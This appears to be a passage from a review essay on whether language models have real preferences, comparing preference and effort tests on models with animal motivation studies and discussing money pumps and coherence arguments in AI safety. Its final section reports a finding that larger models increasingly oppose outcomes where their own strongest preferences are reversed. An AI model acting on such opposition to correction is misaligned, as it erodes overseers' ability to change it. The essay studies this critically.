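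Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay up to $400 for flight X and $300 for flight Y, and the airlines charge $350 and $280. Flight X then leaves the person $50 better off and flight Y $20, so Y would have to be $30 cheaper to match X. If the model instead answers that Y would have to be $80 cheaper, no pair of dollar values for the flights fits all its answers.

Ford and colleagues ran nine such tests on each model, pairing flights, flats and hotel rooms with three descriptions of a person each. Five of the six models failed all nine tests, and the sixth failed four. Even the best-fitting dollar values differed from the models' average answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and flats, and by 19% to 45% for hotel rooms. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two ways of asking clearly favoured different offers.

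This is a much stricter test than ranking, because a model can order a hundred flights perfectly and still give dollar amounts that don't add up. People's stated prices also depend on how researchers ask, and Ford and colleagues did not test people on the same questions. The models were judging what someone else would pay, so their failures show how well they represent a user and are weak evidence about their own preferences. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) avoids asking for amounts by varying the prices of hotel rooms and inferring the value of a view from the model's choices.

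Models do better when they have to divide a budget. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend in four areas, including food and gambles. Its average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.997 in each area, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But each budget covered only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets. A model that always spent half its money on each good would score a perfect 1, so this result has the same weakness as the worm's.

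Later tests that Andrews summarises had less favourable results. One found that telling a model to act as a particular expert, such as a biotechnologist, made its budget choices substantially less consistent. Another found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, though models that reasoned for longer did much better. Andrews suggests penalising models for inconsistency during training. This might well make them more useful, but passing a consistency test would then mainly show that the training had worked, and researchers would need other evidence that the model had preferences.

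### What an animal will pay

A preference may be too weak to matter. A hen that chooses a cage with wood shavings over one with a wire floor may badly want to scratch and dust-bathe, or may find the shavings only slightly nicer. In 1983 the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins, who pioneered preference tests for farm animals, proposed that researchers tell these cases apart by making the preferred option harder to get, much as economists distinguish necessities from luxuries by how demand changes when the price rises.

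Suppose a hen opens a door to food 20 times a day when the door is light, and 19 times when it is heavy. She opens a door to shavings 20 times a day when it is light but only 5 times when it is heavy. She wants both, but the difference in how much she wants them shows only when the doors are heavy. In experiments of this kind, hens about to lay an egg have worked as hard to reach a nest as they work for food after several hours without it.

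In 2001 Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough put farmed mink in cages with doors leading to several extra compartments. One had a pool of water, and others had things such as toys, a raised platform or a second nest. The experimenters added weights to the doors, and the mink pushed heavier weights to reach the pool than to reach anything else. When the experimenters shut them out of the pool for a day, the mink produced more of the stress hormone cortisol, much as they did when they went without food. The hormone measurement matters because it agrees with the results of the door test but does not depend on the animals' choices.

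Other experiments set a reward against an injury. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Crabs in a less preferred kind of shell were more likely to abandon it. If leaving were a simple reflex to the shock, the kind of shell would have made no difference.

Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch (2025) ask when trade-offs like this are evidence that an animal feels pain. *C. elegans* also makes them, although the circuit responsible seems too simple to support conscious experience. A hungry worm is more likely than a well-fed one to cross a barrier of harmful concentrated sugar to reach an attractive odour. Brown and Birch argue that the worm's behaviour does not discredit all such evidence, and that whether a trade-off indicates pain depends on its kind and the mechanism behind it. Whether an animal has a preference that guides what it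 does is a narrower question, and the crossing is some evidence that the worm has one, because it gives something up to reach the odour.

### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models will also do more for an outcome they rank highly. They began by fitting utilities to seven models' choices among four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome.

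The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not shown the outcome, judged which of the two entries was better. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 of these pairs and ran the same kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt.

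| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

If the promised outcomes had no effect, the highly ranked ones would win half the time, and 51.2% is indistinguishable from that. The top of the interval is 3.6 points above 50%, while the win rate for the plea for effort was 26.8 points above it. So if the outcomes affect quality at all, the effect is probably no more than about an eighth as large as that of asking the model to try hard.

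Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several other explanations. Compared with the same prompt, the plea improved the models' work and a highly ranked outcome did not, so the models were not already doing their best. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing the essays did not help. A highly ranked outcome also hardly changed the writing itself. It added fewer than 2 words to an essay or to a report on a technical failure, while the plea added about 17 words to an essay and 66 to a report.

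One explanation for the pattern is that developers train models to follow instructions. A plea for effort is an instruction, and telling a model that it is a world-class translator is in effect one too, but offering a prize is not. On this account, the model works to the standard that the prompt seems to call for, whatever happens afterwards. Many people would want the same from a human translator, who should not do worse work for a client whose politics she dislikes. The result would then show that training has kept a model's rankings separate from its work, and the rankings could still be preferences of some kind.

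The experiment did not include the strongest current models, as Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge, and it had no human writers for comparison. People who say they would rather save pandas than frogs might not write a better essay for the pandas either. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much an ordinary human preference would affect the quality of an essay.

### Whether a promise counts as a payment

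The mink got to swim every time they opened the heavy door. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, there was no sponsor, no pandas were saved, and the model had no experience of a prize being delivered. A model that treats the promise as part of a story has no reason to work for it. Experience can make a large difference even to simple choices. In early tests by Dawkins, hens that had lived in battery cages at first chose a cage over an outdoor run, but came to prefer the run once they had used it.

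The harmful outcomes are the best answer to this objection. They were just as hypothetical, yet the models' work got worse when winning would have funded something harmful, so the text about the sponsor evidently influenced them. But developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and mentioning such a project may trigger that training whether or not the model treats the harm as real. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, and removed outright refusals before comparing quality. The result weakens the objection by showing that a promised outcome can affect the work, but it does not show that the models expected anyone to keep the promise.

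Animals also show that they value something in ways other than working for it. Berridge's rats with almost no dopamine would not feed themselves, but their faces reacted normally to sugar. Measuring only their effort would suggest that sugar had no value to them. A language model has no facial reactions, so if its rankings do not affect its effort, researchers need another independent measure of value.

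Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, came closer to offering a real reward. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let each model move around a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 messages. One room had messages on the topics the model had named, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive chores, and criticism of the model. The models toured all four rooms before choosing among them.

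In some sessions, the model had to pay to enter rooms after it had read four messages. It had 200 coins, and entry cost 20 coins for its favourite topics, 10 each for coding and chores, and 2 for criticism. In other sessions the model earned coins for entering, with 2 for its favourite topics and 20 for criticism. Tagliabue and Dung found reliable correlations between the models' stated preferences and their behaviour, though these were stronger in some models and conditions than in others.

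The clear advantage of this design over a promise is that a model that entered a room really did receive the messages. Each session also lasted a fixed 10 or 20 minutes, so time spent in one room left less for the others, much as the worm could not feed in both streams at once. The coins are less convincing as a cost, because the model could afford to enter the most expensive room ten times and could read there without paying again. Coins had no use except to open doors, and like the levels in BioBlue they were only numbers in a prompt. A model that accepted criticism for 20 coins might simply have treated collecting coins as the aim of the game.

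Like Geoff Keeling and colleagues in 2024, Tagliabue and Dung drew on motivational trade-off tests in animals. In Keeling's experiment, models played a game in which the option that scored the most points came with a stated amount of pain. Some models gave up points once the stated pain was high enough. The pain existed only in the instructions, so the experiment shows more about how models reason about pain than about what they will endure.

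A test closer to the mink's weighted doors would make a model work for access to a topic. An experimenter could require it to copy out 10 lines of text before each message on a favourite topic, then 100, then 1,000, and record when it stops choosing the topic. Repeating the test with a topic it had ranked low would show whether it was only following instructions. Some developers already give models choices with real consequences. Anthropic has given two Claude models a tool that ends abusive conversations. But using the tool requires no work, so it can reveal a preference without showing how strong the preference is.

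Other studies find that measured preferences predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when they answered one-off questions than when they played strategic games. A fitted utility function therefore seems to be a decent guide to what a model will say about similar outcomes, but a poor guide to how hard it will try or how it will behave in strategic games.

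### How a money pump works

Some writers on AI safety expect these inconsistencies to disappear as AI improves, because an inconsistent chooser can lose money. Suppose an AI agent that books travel has circular preferences among three hotels. It will pay a trader $1 for each of three swaps and end up with its original booking, like the person in Glimcher's example who paid a cent for each swap of fruit. This scheme, called a money pump, works only if each preference is worth more than $1 to the agent and the agent judges every offer separately. The agent might refuse the first offer if it could foresee the later ones, or the last if it remembered its original booking.

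Harris describes a shorter pump, in which an agent pays $1 to swap an apple for an orange and another $1 to swap back. A language model with a strong bias towards whichever option is listed first could be exploited this way even if its ranking were transitive. The trader would only need to offer two nearly identical hotels and always list the swap first. The person using the model could easily prevent this by asking every question in both orders. According to Andrews, researchers have already shown that real models have inconsistent preferences and probabilities that make them vulnerable to money pumps and to combinations of bets they are certain to lose.

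The argument about AI holds that any agent that fails to maximise expected utility can be exploited, and that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and will therefore maximise expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems* objects that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention exploitation, so predicting that an AI will meet the theorem's four conditions requires a separate argument for each.

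Completeness is a good example of how hard that can be. Suppose an agent has no ranking between a seaside holiday and a mountain holiday, even if the seaside holiday costs $10 more. It might swap the seaside holiday for the mountain one, then swap that for the more expensive seaside holiday, and so lose $10. But it can avoid the loss without ranking the two holidays by following the rule "never accept something worse than what I have already given up".

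### Whether AI would avoid exploitation

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) examines the argument step by step and rejects it. He accepts that money pumps exist for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds none for continuity. An agent violates continuity if, for instance, it would never risk a disaster for a gain, however small the risk. Such an agent would pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and would also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. This may be unwise, but the penny buys a lower risk of disaster, so the agent does not suffer a guaranteed loss.

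Bales also doubts that competition will remove every inconsistency that a trader could exploit. Company boards survive in competitive markets even though majority voting can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three board members rank three plans from best to worst. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies presumably keep voting because few people can exploit the cycle, or because the benefits of voting outweigh the risk.

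Consistent preferences also protect an agent from exploitation less than they seem to. A fraudster, or someone who knows more about the stock market, can take money from a perfectly consistent investor. Full consistency has drawbacks too. Computing the choice with the highest expected utility is often intractable, and an investor who works on removing inconsistencies has less time to learn about finance. An AI might not even want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with a transitive ranking must lack one of these preferences. A successor that preferred A to C would use resources to replace C with A, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse.

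The last step of the argument is that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would tell us what it will do. This fails because some utility function fits any behaviour unless we restrict what utility may depend on. Bales thinks a weaker claim survives, which is that pressure to be competent will probably push advanced AI towards consistency, especially in situations it meets often and where someone is likely to exploit its inconsistencies. This is plausible and fits the finding that larger models have fewer cycles in their preferences. It is also enough for some defenders of the original argument, who expect only that advanced AI will be too consistent for people to rely on its contradictions to stop it.

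### Coherence without ambition

An AI that no trader could exploit might still want very little. For example, an agent that assigns a utility of 1 to being left alone and 0 to everything else has complete and transitive preferences. The consistency conditions constrain how preferences relate to one another, but not what they are about, how far into the future they extend, or how much the agent will do to satisfy them.

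Animals can choose consistently without having ambitious goals. Rivalan's mice passed every test of consistency in choosing between water dispensers, but their preferences concerned the next drink and gave no reason to expect larger goals. Yamada's marmosets had about a third as many cycles in their choices when hungry as when full, so hunger made them much more coherent without giving them any goal larger than food. Bales and Harris both cite evidence that many animals choose more consistently than people do. If coherence produced ambition, we should expect those animals to be more ambitious than people.

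Ambition therefore needs separate evidence, and Mazeika and colleagues provide a little. They scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and compared these scores with the models' utilities. Preference cycles became rarer as models improved, but the link between utility and non-coercive power stayed moderate and did not grow. More capable models ranked outcomes lower if they gave an AI coercive power. But larger models were more opposed to outcomes in which someone had reversed the model's own strongest preferences, which would be worrying in a system that acted on that opposition. All these rankings come from questions about imagined outcomes, and rankings of this kind had no detectable effect on how hard the models worked in Zhou and Ackerman's study.
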